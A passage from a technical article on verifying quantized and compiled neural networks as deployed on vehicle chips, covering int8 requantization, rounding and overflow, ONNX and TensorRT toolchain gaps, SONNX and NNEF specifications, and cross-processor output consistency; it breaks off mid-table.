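# Verifying quantized and compiled neural networks as deployed on automotive hardware

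## What runs on the vehicle chip and why a proof may not cover it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a neural network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in some region, including untested ones. This is useful in vehicles because a car may rely on neural networks to find pedestrians in a camera image or estimate the charge left in its battery, and tests can cover only a small fraction of the inputs those networks will receive on the road.

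A program that attempts such a proof is a verifier. Nearly all verifiers analyze the *idealized model*, which is the trained network treated as a function on real numbers, with no rounding. The car runs the *deployed model*, which is the function that a compiled program computes on a particular chip, with that chip's number formats, rounding and order of operations. For example, *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) mentions that Tesla's FSD chip stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. The two models usually give nearly the same outputs, but a proof holds only for the exact function it concerns.

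### Layers, properties and verifiers

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of biases $b$, giving $z = Wx + b$. It then applies an activation function to each entry of $z$. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so $a = \max(0, z)$. The convolution layers in camera networks compute the same kind of weighted sum, but reuse the same few weights at every position in the image. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant.

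A verification property consists of an input region $D$ and a safe set $S$. The network $f$ has the property if $f(x)$ lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $D$. For an image classifier, $D$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel, and $S$ every output in which the correct class has the highest score. The margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds a rival's, so proving the property means showing that the smallest margin over $D$ is positive.

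As an example with two weights, let the margin be $m = 0.34x_1 - 0.31x_2$, let both inputs lie between 0.50 and 0.52, and require $m > 0$. The margin is smallest at $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.52$, where it equals $0.34 \times 0.50 - 0.31 \times 0.52 = 0.0088$. This is positive, so the property holds for the idealized model.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. The sound method that takes the least computation is bound propagation. It starts with each input's range of possible values and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. In the example, $0.34x_1$ lies in [0.1700, 0.1768] and $0.31x_2$ in [0.1550, 0.1612], so $m$ lies in [0.0088, 0.0218]. In deeper networks, plain intervals soon become too wide because interval arithmetic ignores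 that two neurons may depend on the same input. If two neurons have the same value $x$ between 0.50 and 0.52, their difference is zero, but subtracting their intervals gives [−0.02, 0.02].

CROWN, a widely used refinement, bounds each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, then substitutes the resulting linear expressions backwards through the network to the inputs. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) implements a variant, α-CROWN, that adjusts the slope of the lower line by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Even then, the computed interval for the margin may include zero when the true minimum is positive. The verifier must then answer "unknown", so bound propagation alone is incomplete.

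Complete methods deal with the ReLUs case by case. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) verifier writes the network and the *negation* of the property as one logical formula. For each ReLU, the formula requires that either $z \geq 0$ and $a = z$, or $z < 0$ and $a = 0$. A solver searches for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, they include a counterexample, an input in $D$ whose output lies outside $S$. If it shows that none exist, the property holds.

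A MILP verifier (for mixed-integer linear programming) minimizes the margin under linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable $q$ for each ReLU of uncertain sign. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, give the usual encoding:

$$a \geq z, \quad a \geq 0, \quad a \leq z + M(1-q), \quad a \leq Mq, \quad q \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $M$ is a number at least as large as the largest possible $|z|$. Setting $q = 1$ forces $a = z$, and $q = 0$ forces $a = 0$. In the worst case, each additional $q$ doubles the number of combinations, so these tools first run bound propagation to determine the sign of as many $z$ values as they can. Branch-and-bound verifiers split the problem on one uncertain ReLU at a time and run bound propagation again on each half. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the field's annual contest in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition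 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### From the training framework to the chip

Suppose an engineer trains a camera network in PyTorch, a common training framework, and wants to run it on a vehicle computer. Several tools rewrite the network on the way. The order of the middle stages varies between toolchains, but the changes are roughly these:

| Stage | Weights | Number format | Operations and their order |
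|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Trained values | 32-bit floating point | The framework's own layers and library routines |
| Exchange file | Same values | 32-bit floating point | Standard operators, with no stated order of additions inside them |
| Quantizer | Integers, each standing for a multiple of a scale | 8-bit integers, 32-bit biases | Extra scaling, rounding and clamping between layers |
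| Graph optimizer | New values where neighbouring layers merge | Mostly the same | Fewer, fused operations |
| Kernel selection | Same values, sometimes in a new memory layout | Possibly lower precision in some layers | An order of additions that depends on the kernel |
| Engine on the chip | Part of a binary file | Formats that the chip supports | One program for one type of device |

The exchange file is usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that describes a network as a graph of standard operators. Verifiers also read ONNX, so the proof is normally about this file, while the chip runs a program compiled from it. The file leaves much of the arithmetic unspecified. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the ONNX documentation for convolution, the central operation of most camera networks,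 consists of one descriptive sentence with no mathematical definition.

Engineers quantize networks to reduce computation and memory traffic. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021), the computing resources needed for digital arithmetic typically grow between linearly and quadratically with the number of bits. Eight-bit values also need a quarter of the memory traffic of 32-bit ones.

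The graph optimizer runs next. ONNX Runtime, an open-source engine for running ONNX files, applies all its optimization levels by default. It computes constant parts of the graph in advance, deletes redundant nodes and fuses neighbouring ones. A typical fusion merges a convolution with the batch normalization layer after it, which rescales each channel by constants fixed at the end of training. The merged layer computes the same function in real arithmetic, but its new weights round differently in finite precision. With a weight of 0.34, a normalization factor of 0.5 and a quantization step of 0.1, merging first gives 0.17, which rounds to 0.2. Quantizing first gives 0.3, which the factor then halves to 0.15. A few GPU optimizations are approximations even in real arithmetic. One of these, which users have to switch on, replaces the GELU activation function.

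The inference compiler then chooses a kernel, or low-level processor routine, for each operation. On NVIDIA hardware the compiler is TensorRT, whose builder times candidate kernels and keeps the fastest (NVIDIA, *How TensorRT Works*). Timing is noisy, so two builds from the same file may use different kernels, which generally add floating-point numbers in a different order. The order can change the result because each addition rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) has an example in 64-bit arithmetic: $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, taken from left to right, gives 0 because the format can't represent $2^{53} + 1$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

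NVIDIA states that, apart from two special layer types, a built engine produces the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment. Developers can also use a saved timing cache to make the builder repeat its choices. However, the output for an image may change with its position in a batch or with the other images in the batch, which is relevant to a car with several cameras. By default, an engine works only on the type of GPU it was built on, and NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* lists the option of building for several types as unsupported on DRIVE OS, the company's automotive platform. A new GPU type therefore requires a new engine, which may compute a different function.

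The model that runs on a neural accelerator (NPU) can differ even more from the file. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) gave a Qualcomm accelerator an ONNX file that already contained quantization scales. The toolchain ignored the scales, and the model compiled and ran without any error, but its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. Another vendor's compiler rejected the same type of file, which is a better failure because it is visible.

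### The basic int8 scheme

The standard recipe for 8-bit inference comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, and underlies Google's TensorFlow Lite. Each stored integer $q$ stands for a real number

$$r = S(q - Z)$$

where the scale $S$ is the size of one step and the zero point $Z$ is the integer that stands for exactly 0. An exact zero matters in practice because convolutions pad the borders of an image with zeros. In the basic scheme all weights of a layer share one scale and zero point, and all of its activations share another.

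To compute one output of a layer, the chip multiplies 8-bit weights $q_1$ by 8-bit inputs $q_2$ and sums the products in a 32-bit integer, the accumulator. With signed 8-bit values and both zero points at 0, no product exceeds 16,384 in size, so the accumulator has room for more than 130,000 of them. The bias is a 32-bit integer with scale $S_1S_2$, the scale of the accumulator itself, so the chip can add it directly. The accumulator is too wide for the next layer's input. Requantization brings it back to 8 bits:

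$$q_3 = Z_3 + M\sum_j (q_{1,j} - Z_1)(q_{2,j} - Z_2), \qquad M = \frac{S_1 S_2}{S_3}$$

$M$ is the only number here that is not an integer. Jacob and colleagues found that it always lies between 0 and 1, and they write it as $2^{-n}M_0$, with $M_0$ at least 0.5 and below 1. The chip stores $M_0$ as a 32-bit integer, multiplies by it, shifts the result right by $n$ bits with rounding, and clamps it to the 8-bit range. A ReLU adds almost no computation because it is a tighter clamp.

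Integer addition is exact as long as the accumulator does not overflow, so, unlike in floating point, the order of the sum does not affect the result. Shin notes that implementations can still differ in the rescaling step, for instance in how they round.

### A proof lost in two weights

Now put the earlier example through this scheme, with a weight step of 0.1, an input step of 0.02 and all zero points at 0. The weights 0.34 and −0.31 become 3 and −3. The inputs 0.50 and 0.52 become 25 and 26, and no other integer lies in the region, so the deployed model can receive only four different inputs:

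| Stored inputs | Idealized margin | Accumulator | Deployed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (25, 25) | 0.0150 | 0 | 0 |
| (25, 26) | 0.0088 | −3 | −0.006 |
| (26, 25) | 0.0218 | 3 | 0.006 |
| (26, 26) | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 |

At (25, 26) the accumulator holds $3 \times 25 - 3 \times 26 = -3$, so the rival class wins, and at two more points the classes tie. The property is therefore false for the deployed network, even though the proof was correct. Requantization can also erase the remaining differences between the classes. With an output step of 0.02, the multiplier $M$ is 0.1, so 3 and −3 scale to 0.3 and −0.3, both of which round to 0, and all four inputs end in a tie.

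A step of 0.1 can easily occur in a real layer, though it would be a strange choice for these two weights alone. With integers from −127 to 127 and one scale for the whole layer, a single weight of 12.7 elsewhere in the layer forces a step of 0.1 on all the others. Jacob and colleagues list such outliers among the common causes of accuracy loss. With a step of 0.01, the weights become 34 and −31, the accumulator at (25, 26) holds 44, and the deployed margin is 0.0088, the same as in the proof. Whether the proof holds for the deployed network therefore depends on a quantizer setting that is not part of the verifier's input.

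### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues call this general problem the *implementation gap*. They write $f$ for the network as its developers implemented it and $f^*$ for its ONNX version. Verifiers prove properties of $f^*$, and most publications, they say, assume without saying so that $f$ has the same properties. A vehicle adds at least one more function, the engine that the inference compiler derived from $f^*$. Besides the changes already described, Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the gap to parallel threads whose timing affects the order of additions, and to mathematical libraries that do not always round functions such as the exponential correctly.

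Floating-point arithmetic can break a property even without quantization. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) examines the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ grows, but in 32-bit floating point it can. At $x = 15$ it returns 0.9375, and at an $x$ larger by about 0.000003 it returns roughly 0.93749994, because the sum in the denominator rounds up.

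How to state the verification problem properly is clearest in Szász and colleagues. They write the deployed network as $r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E})$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\mathcal{E}$ for the whole environment: number formats, hardware, software optimizations and order of operations. If the order can vary from run to run, $r$ returns a set of possible outputs, and the property must hold for every one of them. It follows that a verifier can be sound for the idealized model and unsound for the deployed one. Running the verifier itself in exact arithmetic does not help, since it would then bound the wrong function more precisely. (Rounding inside the verifier is a separate weakness, which can produce false certificates even about the idealized model; LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their tool and its leading competitors are sound only up to floating-point rounding.)

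Conversely, a counterexample to the idealized model may be harmless on the chip. The competition rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe partly allow for this. When tools disagreed, a claimed violation counted only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample, which the organizers tested by running the input through ONNX Runtime. A claim of proof can't be checked this way because nobody can run every input in a region, so a proof that fails only on the deployed model can go unnoticed.

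The gap matters to carmakers because the safety standards concern the system in the vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, the exposure to it and its controllability, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. The ASIL sets how strict development and evidence must be, including for individual software units and, through tool qualification, the tools that produce them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends the framework to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements.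 According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers must first decide where ISO 26262 applies unchanged and where ISO/PAS 8800 must adapt it.

Every way of closing the gap starts from an exact description of the deployed arithmetic. From there, engineers have these options, several of which they can combine:

- Verify the floating-point program itself, with a tool that accounts for its number format, its rounding and every order of operations the chip may use.
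- Verify the integer model directly, by encoding its rounding and clamping for a solver that works on integers or bit strings.
- Prove the property of the idealized model with margin to spare, and then prove a quantization error bound, an upper limit on the difference between the two models' outputs, that is smaller than the margin (in the example the difference reaches 0.0158 against a margin of 0.0088, so this route rightly fails).
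- Prove for each compilation that the output program matches the model that went in, a technique called translation validation.
- Generate simple inference code that spells out its own order of operations, so that ordinary program-analysis and proof tools can handle it.
- Prove that the property survives bit flips in memory and logic, since all the other routes assume that the hardware executes the program correctly.

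## Writing down exactly what the deployed model computes

An engineer needs a written specification of the deployed model's arithmetic before proving anything about the model or checking its code against a proof. The specification should be precise enough that two people who implement it separately get the same output bits for every input.

Much of the published work on this task comes from aviation. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describe a network at four levels of detail, each of which includes the one before:

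- Level 0 is the mathematics, with every operator a function on real numbers or integers.
- Level 1 adds the number formats, and what happens when a result falls outside a format's range.
- Level 2 adds the order of all scalar operations and the approximations that stand in for functions such as the exponential.
- Level 3 adds the mapping onto registers and arithmetic units, with the rounding of each operation. Here the deployed outputs equal the training framework's outputs exactly.

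Most verifiers work at level 0. An integer network needs little from level 2, because integer sums don't depend on their order unless something overflows, but it needs all of level 1 and the rounding rules from level 3. For one quantized convolution layer and the softmax that ends the network, the specification might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | 3×3 convolution, stride 1, one row or column of padding on each side, filled with the input zero point |
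| Scales | One weight scale per output channel, one scale and zero point for all inputs, another pair for all outputs |
| Accumulator | Signed 32-bit, with no narrower intermediate sums |
| Multiplier | A 32-bit integer and a right shift for each channel |
| Rounding | Once, after the whole shift, with ties away from zero |
| Clamping | To [−128, 127] after adding the output zero point; for a ReLU, the lower limit is the zero point |
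| Fused operations | Bias and ReLU inside the layer, with no rounding between them |
| Remaining floating point | Softmax in 32-bit format, terms added in index order, no fused multiply-add |
| Identity | SHA-256 hash of the engine file, plus the versions of ONNX, the compiler and the runtime libraries |

With per-channel scales, each output channel has its own scale, so the outlying weight of 12.7 in the earlier example would reduce precision only in its own channel. The arithmetic also changes, because each channel $i$ then has its own multiplier, $M_i = S_{1,i}S_2/S_3$, and its own unit for the bias.

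The hash ties the document to one binary. If a rebuild selects different kernels, the engine file and its hash change, so the engineer knows that the old evidence may no longer apply. An engine can also call library code outside its file, so a hash of the engine alone is not enough. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) adds an onboard check in which the computer verifies a checksum of the network's parameters at power-on, before it runs the network.

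### Rounding in requantization

Requantization multiplies the accumulator by $M$ and rounds. Suppose the accumulator holds 250, $M$ is 0.01 and the output zero point is 0. The exact product is 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3.

One kernel might do this multiplication in 32-bit floating point. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.01 is slightly less than 0.01, but the product still rounds to exactly 2.5. Rounding that to an integer with half-to-even, the usual floating-point default, gives 2.

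An integer-only kernel can write 0.01 as $0.64 \times 2^{-6}$ and store 0.64 as the integer 1,374,389,535, which is $0.64 \times 2^{31}$ to the nearest whole number. It multiplies this by 250, drops 31 bits with rounding to get 160, and shifts right by 6 more bits. Since 160/64 is again exactly 2.5, rounding half away from zero gives 3. Two more variants show how much depends on the details:

| Method | Value before the last rounding | Result for 250 | Result for −250 |
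|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, ties to even | 2.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Fixed point in two steps, ties away from zero | 160/64 = 2.5 | 3 | −3 |
| Fixed point in two steps, ties upward | 160/64 = 2.5 | 3 | −2 |
| Fixed point in one 37-bit shift, any nearest rule | 2.5000000005 | 3 | −3 |

The last row is not a tie, because the stored multiplier is slightly above 0.01 and the excess remains when there is no intermediate rounding. A specification must therefore give the multiplier's exact bits and the number of times the kernel rounds, as well as the tie rule.

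In the earlier two-weight example, the output step is 0.02, so a difference of one unit is more than twice the idealized margin of 0.0088. Processors with different integer kernels disagreed on roughly 4% of test images, and Shin attributes those disagreements to this rescaling step.

### When the accumulator overflows

Let $w_j$ be the stored weights of one output channel after subtracting their zero point, $b$ its stored bias and $X$ the largest possible size of an input after the same subtraction. A signed accumulator of $k$ bits can't overflow if

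$$X\sum_j |w_j| + |b| \leq 2^{k-1} - 1$$

The weights are fixed after training, so a script can check this for every channel. The condition also covers every partial sum, whatever the order of addition. This matters on hardware that saturates, which replaces any sum beyond the format's limit with the limit itself. If a partial sum saturates, the final result is wrong even when the true total fits.

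For 8-bit networks, the check usually succeeds without looking at the weights. If the zero points are 0, each product is at most 16,384, so 131,071 products add up to at most 2,147,467,264. This is within the 32-bit maximum of 2,147,483,647, but one more product could exceed it. A 3×3 convolution over 512 channels adds only 4,608 products. If the input zero point is not 0, the difference $q - Z$ can reach 255, and only 65,793 products are guaranteed to fit, which is still ample.

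A more realistic danger is that the processor computes intermediate sums in fewer bits than the accumulator has. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) points to PMADDUBSW, an x86 instruction that adds neighbouring products in a saturating 16-bit format before they reach the 32-bit accumulator. For example, 255 × 127 + 255 × 127 is 64,770, but the instruction returns 32,767. The entry "Accumulator: 32-bit" would be false for such a processor unless the sum of every pair of products fits in 16 bits. The documentation of common inference libraries treats this saturation as an accuracy problem and recommends smaller weights or a reduced weight range.

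With 16-bit values, one worst-case product takes up half the range of a 32-bit accumulator and two overflow it, so the engineer has to use the actual weights or ranges to rule out overflow. Valot and colleagues did this for a recurrent network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff. The original cell used ReLUs, whose outputs could grow without limit, and the team replaced them with clamps to [0, 1]. They then used interval bound propagation, the verifier technique from the previous section, to show that every intermediate value fits its number format. They also require the norm of each weight matrix, a measure of its overall size, to stay below its value before training. New parameters that pass this check can go into the helicopter without a code change.

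### Why the ONNX file does not settle these questions

ONNX defines operators and leaves their implementation to various runtimes. This independence from any one chip explains both its popularity and its gaps. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, ONNX gives the mathematics of level 0, sometimes without critical details, but falls short of level 1 because it doesn't define what happens when a value is outside a number format's range.

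ONNX specifies some quantized operators more fully than others. *QLinearConv*, for quantized convolution, allows weight scales per tensor or per output channel and requires a 32-bit bias whose scale is the input scale times the weight scale. Its entry does not specify a rounding rule, multiplier format or accumulator width. *QLinearMatMul*, for quantized matrix products, and *QuantizeLinear*, which converts real values to integers, both require rounding ties to even. *QuantizeLinear* also lists the range to clamp to. The *QLinearConv* entry does not require the same rounding rule, though an implementer might reasonably assume it applies.

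QuantizeLinear rounds before adding the zero point, and this order can change the result. With a value of 2.5 and a zero point of 1, rounding first gives 2 + 1 = 3, while adding first gives 3.5, which rounds to 4.

Many quantized ONNX files contain no QLinearConv. They keep the floating-point convolution and surround it with pairs of quantize and dequantize operators (the QDQ format). The runtime recognizes this pattern and substitutes an integer kernel, so the processor carries out a different calculation from the one in the file. The ONNX Runtime code change *fix(quantization): validate bias scale in QDQ Conv → QLinearConv fusion* addresses one way this can go wrong. Before the change, the runtime checked that the bias was a 32-bit integer but didn't check its scale. Now it skips the substitution if the scale is off by more than 1%. A scale that is 0.9% off still passes, and for a stored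 bias of 100,000 the error is about 900 accumulator units, so a specification for proof should require an exact match.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the standard language for stating verification properties. It lets users declare which number types a verifier should use, such as 64-bit floating point or 32-bit integers, which the first version had no way to state. Because ONNX has no formal semantics, the new language also leaves a place, called a network theory, for a mathematical definition of each ONNX version. An arithmetic specification could go there, but someone still has to write it. Roy and colleagues also say that every verification task should record its ONNX version, which current practice sometimes omits.

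Arm's *TOSA Specification* defines a smaller set of tensor operations, intended to give consistent results on CPUs, GPUs and neural accelerators within stated accuracy limits.

### SONNX and the extended NNEF description

SONNX (Safe ONNX) is a working group within the ONNX community that is writing a stricter ONNX profile for safety-critical systems. IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse, leads the group jointly with Airbus, according to the institute's internship notice *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). Thales, ONERA and the software company Critical Software also take part. The group aims to meet industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard, according to Jenn's 2026 conference talk *SONNX*.

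The code repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives the clearest view of the output so far and covers a subset of the operators. Each operator has a document that explains it in words, mathematics and examples, and lists the restrictions that the profile adds to ONNX. Each also has a formal version in Why3, a program-verification tool, with two layers. The abstract layer gives the mathematical meaning, and the concrete layer implements it on C data structures, with a machine-checked proof that the implementation refines the abstract layer. Why3 then extracts C code from the concrete layer. The repository also specifies one complete network, a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a camera network. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a second paper applies the same method to whole ONNX graphs, and developers can test optimized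 implementations against the verified code.

That last use is probably the nearest one for vehicles, since a carmaker could compare its accelerator with the reference layer by layer. But Roy and colleagues note that the group, formed in 2024, had announced no release date as of 2026. Valot and colleagues object that fixing each operator's algorithm rules out hardware-specific optimizations and makes the code much slower. The objection carries some weight because Valot also co-wrote the group's paper. Automotive accelerators are built to run such optimizations, so a profile that forbids them may work better as a reference than as a deployment format.

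An earlier proposal, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023), uses a different file format, NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), because it is readable text with a public, largely formal specification. The paper shows why this matters with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. For a window of two, Keras's "same" option can add padding on the right and bottom only, while PyTorch pads both sides. On a row of pixels 3, 9, 4, 1, 8, Keras gives 9, 4, 8 and PyTorch gives 3, 9, 8. The outputs have the same length, so a shape check would not detect the difference. An NNEF file lists the padding for every side explicitly.

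NNEF did not formally define when each instruction may run. Gauffriau and colleagues defined this using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the variables that are ready and an instruction runs once all its inputs hold a token. The net therefore represents every valid execution order. They also extended the language for networks that run on several processors. The keyword *graphitem* assigns part of the network to one piece of hardware or software, and *send_var* and *get_var* pass values between the parts. A specification must include these splits to describe the deployed program, and vehicle toolchains can introduce them automatically. In Shin's tests, the compiler from accelerator maker DEEPX put part of a transformer-based detector on the accelerator in 8-bit integers and left the rest on the host CPU in 32-bit floating point.

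The team tested the method on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier with a small network in three parts. The Petri net allowed every execution order they observed, and the mean difference from a PyTorch version was about $10^{-7}$ on 100 random inputs. But they could not find out which convolution algorithm PyTorch used, and NVIDIA's library let them choose an algorithm but did not document its details. Their description therefore specifies the order of the layers, but the order of additions inside a convolution is still unknown.

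### Semantics preservation

With a specification in hand, someone must decide how closely the deployed program has to follow it. ED-324, an aviation standard still in draft, requires *semantics preservation*, and *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* turns this into a testable condition. Let $f$ be the true value, $\hat f_1$ the trained model and $\hat f_2$ the deployed model. For a quality metric $M$ with limit $R$, the engineer looks for a budget $g$ and an error margin $\varepsilon$ such that

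$$|M(f, \hat f_1)| \leq R - g \ \text{ and } \ \max_i |\hat f_1(x_i) - \hat f_2(x_i)| \leq \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |M(f, \hat f_2)| \leq R$$

For the mean absolute error, $g = \varepsilon$, because moving each output by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each error by at most $\varepsilon$. An earlier version of the helicopter weight estimator had a mean error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017, but the margin on the strictest of its eight metrics was only 0.008.

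On 4,288 test samples, the 32-bit floating-point program on an embedded processor deviated by at most 0.0000007. In trials on a server, 16-bit integers deviated by 0.0004 and 14-bit integers by 0.002, and both passed. Twelve-bit integers reached 0.02 and failed, as did bfloat16, a floating-point format with only 8 bits of precision. The 14-bit format failed on a second network, which computes aircraft loads, so a margin measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The tests did not include 8-bit integers.

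This condition preserves test-set statistics, which is weaker than preserving a proof. The maximum is over only the samples $x_i$, so the deviation may be larger at an input between them. Transferring a verified property requires $\varepsilon$ to bound the deviation at every input in the region, and a quantization error bound provides this.

The later helicopter paper set a stricter requirement, that deployed and trained outputs match bit for bit. Eight of nine builds, across two processors and three compilers, met it on the test set, including all four that used 16-bit integers. The exception was a 32-bit floating-point build whose compiler had used fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes $xy + z$ with one rounding instead of two. A compiler option that enforces strict floating-point rules removed the mismatch. Both processors are conventional CPUs, on which the engineers control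 the compiler, but carmakers that use a vendor's neural accelerator often lack that control.

### When a vendor tool replaces the specification

In the Qualcomm failure described earlier, where accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005, only the accuracy on labelled images reveals the problem. Shin's control runs show how to trace the cause. The same file scored 0.753 on an x86 CPU, so the file was sound. An unquantized version scored 0.745 on the accelerator, so the hardware and the image preprocessing were sound too. That left the external scales, which the accelerator had discarded. When Qualcomm's own tool did the quantization, accuracy returned to 0.735, and inference took 748 microseconds instead of 1,052.

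DEEPX's compiler rejected the same type of file and stopped with a *GraphStructureError*, which any build script that halts on errors catches immediately. When given the unquantized model, the compiler did its own quantization and reached 0.766.

Both fixes create a new problem for verification, because the vendor's tool now chooses the scales. A proof about the engineer's integer model may not hold for the vendor's version. The choice of scales can greatly affect accuracy. Shin compared two tools that were both supposed to quantize the convolutional part of the same detector and leave its transformer in floating point. The detection score fell by 36.9% with ONNX Runtime's quantizer and rose by 0.2% with DEEPX's. Shin attributes the difference to calibration, the step that picks activation scales from sample images. One tool used the largest observed value, and the other used a moving average.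 The engineer therefore has to extract the scales from the finished engine, or get them from the vendor, and write the specification from those.

In general, a successful exit code is weak evidence that a tool did what was asked. Shin also saw a conversion between ONNX versions finish without an error but produce an invalid graph. In another case, the software listed a GPU backend as available while the work ran on the CPU, which Shin could see from the timing of 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra discarded a set of runs for a similar reason, and advise checking the runtime's records for the backend used rather than relying on the list of available backends.

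Accuracy tests can detect a collapse in accuracy to 0.005, but they can miss a toolchain that changes a single layer's scale. The two accuracies being compared must also come from the same images, since 1,000-image subsets overstated accuracy by almost 10 percentage points on average in Shin's study. A more sensitive test compares the accelerator's integer outputs, layer by layer, with those of a reference implementation of the specification, using inputs that produce rounding ties and values near the clamping limits. When the vendor doesn't expose intermediate outputs, an engineer can double one scale in the ONNX file and rebuild. If the outputs stay identical on varied inputs, the toolchain probably isn't using that scale.

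## Checking whether different processors give the same output

An engineer with a written specification can check whether each processor in the vehicle follows it. The result also matters for the proof, because a property proved for one deployed model holds on a second processor only if that processor computes the same function over the input region.

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) calls inference *deterministic* if one platform always gives the same output for the same input, and *consistent* if all platforms give the same output for the same input. The outputs of two deterministic chips can still differ on every image, so rerunning a network on one chip doesn't test consistency.

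### Variation between runs on one device

A floating-point sum can vary between runs if the order of its additions varies. On a GPU, many threads may add their partial results to the same memory location using atomic additions. These stop threads from overwriting each other, but the order depends on which thread finishes first. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2026) lists atomics and thread scheduling among the reasons one GPU can give slightly different outputs on repeated runs. An int8 layer's accumulator gives the same sum in any order unless it overflows, but any part of the network that stays in floating point, such as a softmax, can still vary.

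Kernel selection can also change the output. Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers in TensorFlow 2.5 on 11 GPU platforms, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. At the start of each session, TensorFlow timed every available convolution algorithm once and kept the fastest, so a brief delay in memory access could change which one it chose. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 sessions with the same model and image produced six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. The variation disappeared once the team controlled for the choice of algorithm, so atomic operations did not cause it in that setup. The CPUs showed no variation between runs.

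The same effect appears between TensorRT builds, and rerunning a finished engine can't detect it. The engineer has to either rebuild the engine several times and compare the results, or release one binary and never rebuild it.

### Equivalence classes and remaining precision

Schlögl and colleagues measure differences between devices in two ways. They group platforms with identical outputs into *equivalence classes*, so full consistency would put every platform in one class. They also count the leading mantissa bits that two floating-point outputs share before the first difference, and call this count the *remaining precision*. It ranges from 0 to 23 for 32-bit numbers, and for a list of outputs they take the lowest value.

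The 75 platforms produced up to 26 classes for a single model and input. Eleven of them ran the network on GPUs, although later work sometimes describes all 75 as x86 processors. The 64 CPU platforms produced 3 to 16 classes, depending on the model, and the GPUs produced 8 to 10.

On CPUs, the main cause of different outputs was the width of the SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once and so determine how a sum is grouped. With two cores, Intel's Ice Lake processors gave different outputs from all the other CPUs, but with four they matched the older Skylake and Cascade Lake, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions. Assigning a network more cores on a vehicle computer could therefore change its floating-point outputs.

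These differences can change a label, though they rarely do. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors classified an image as a shirt with confidence 0.50000011, while an AMD processor classified it as a coat with confidence 0.49999996. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes a method for constructing inputs whose label depends only on which mathematical library runs the network.

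Schlögl and colleagues also mention earlier reports that converting a model to integer arithmetic removes the deviations entirely. Two 2026 studies of 8-bit networks are relevant to that claim, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

### Two studies of int8 inference

Shin, of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, ran one quantized ResNet-50 image classifier on several processors, using the same file and scales, and counted how many of 1,000 images got the same top-scoring class on two processors. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared complete outputs byte by byte on Raspberry Pi boards. Their first network was a 12-layer classifier for small images, run in ONNX Runtime. They also switched between two of ONNX Runtime's *execution providers*, its interchangeable sets of kernels: the default CPU provider and Google's XNNPACK library. Cortex-A53, A72, A76 and A78AE are ARM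 processor cores.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Agreement in float32 | Agreement in int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | A78AE and A76, same integer kernel | Label | 1000/1000 | 1000/1000 |
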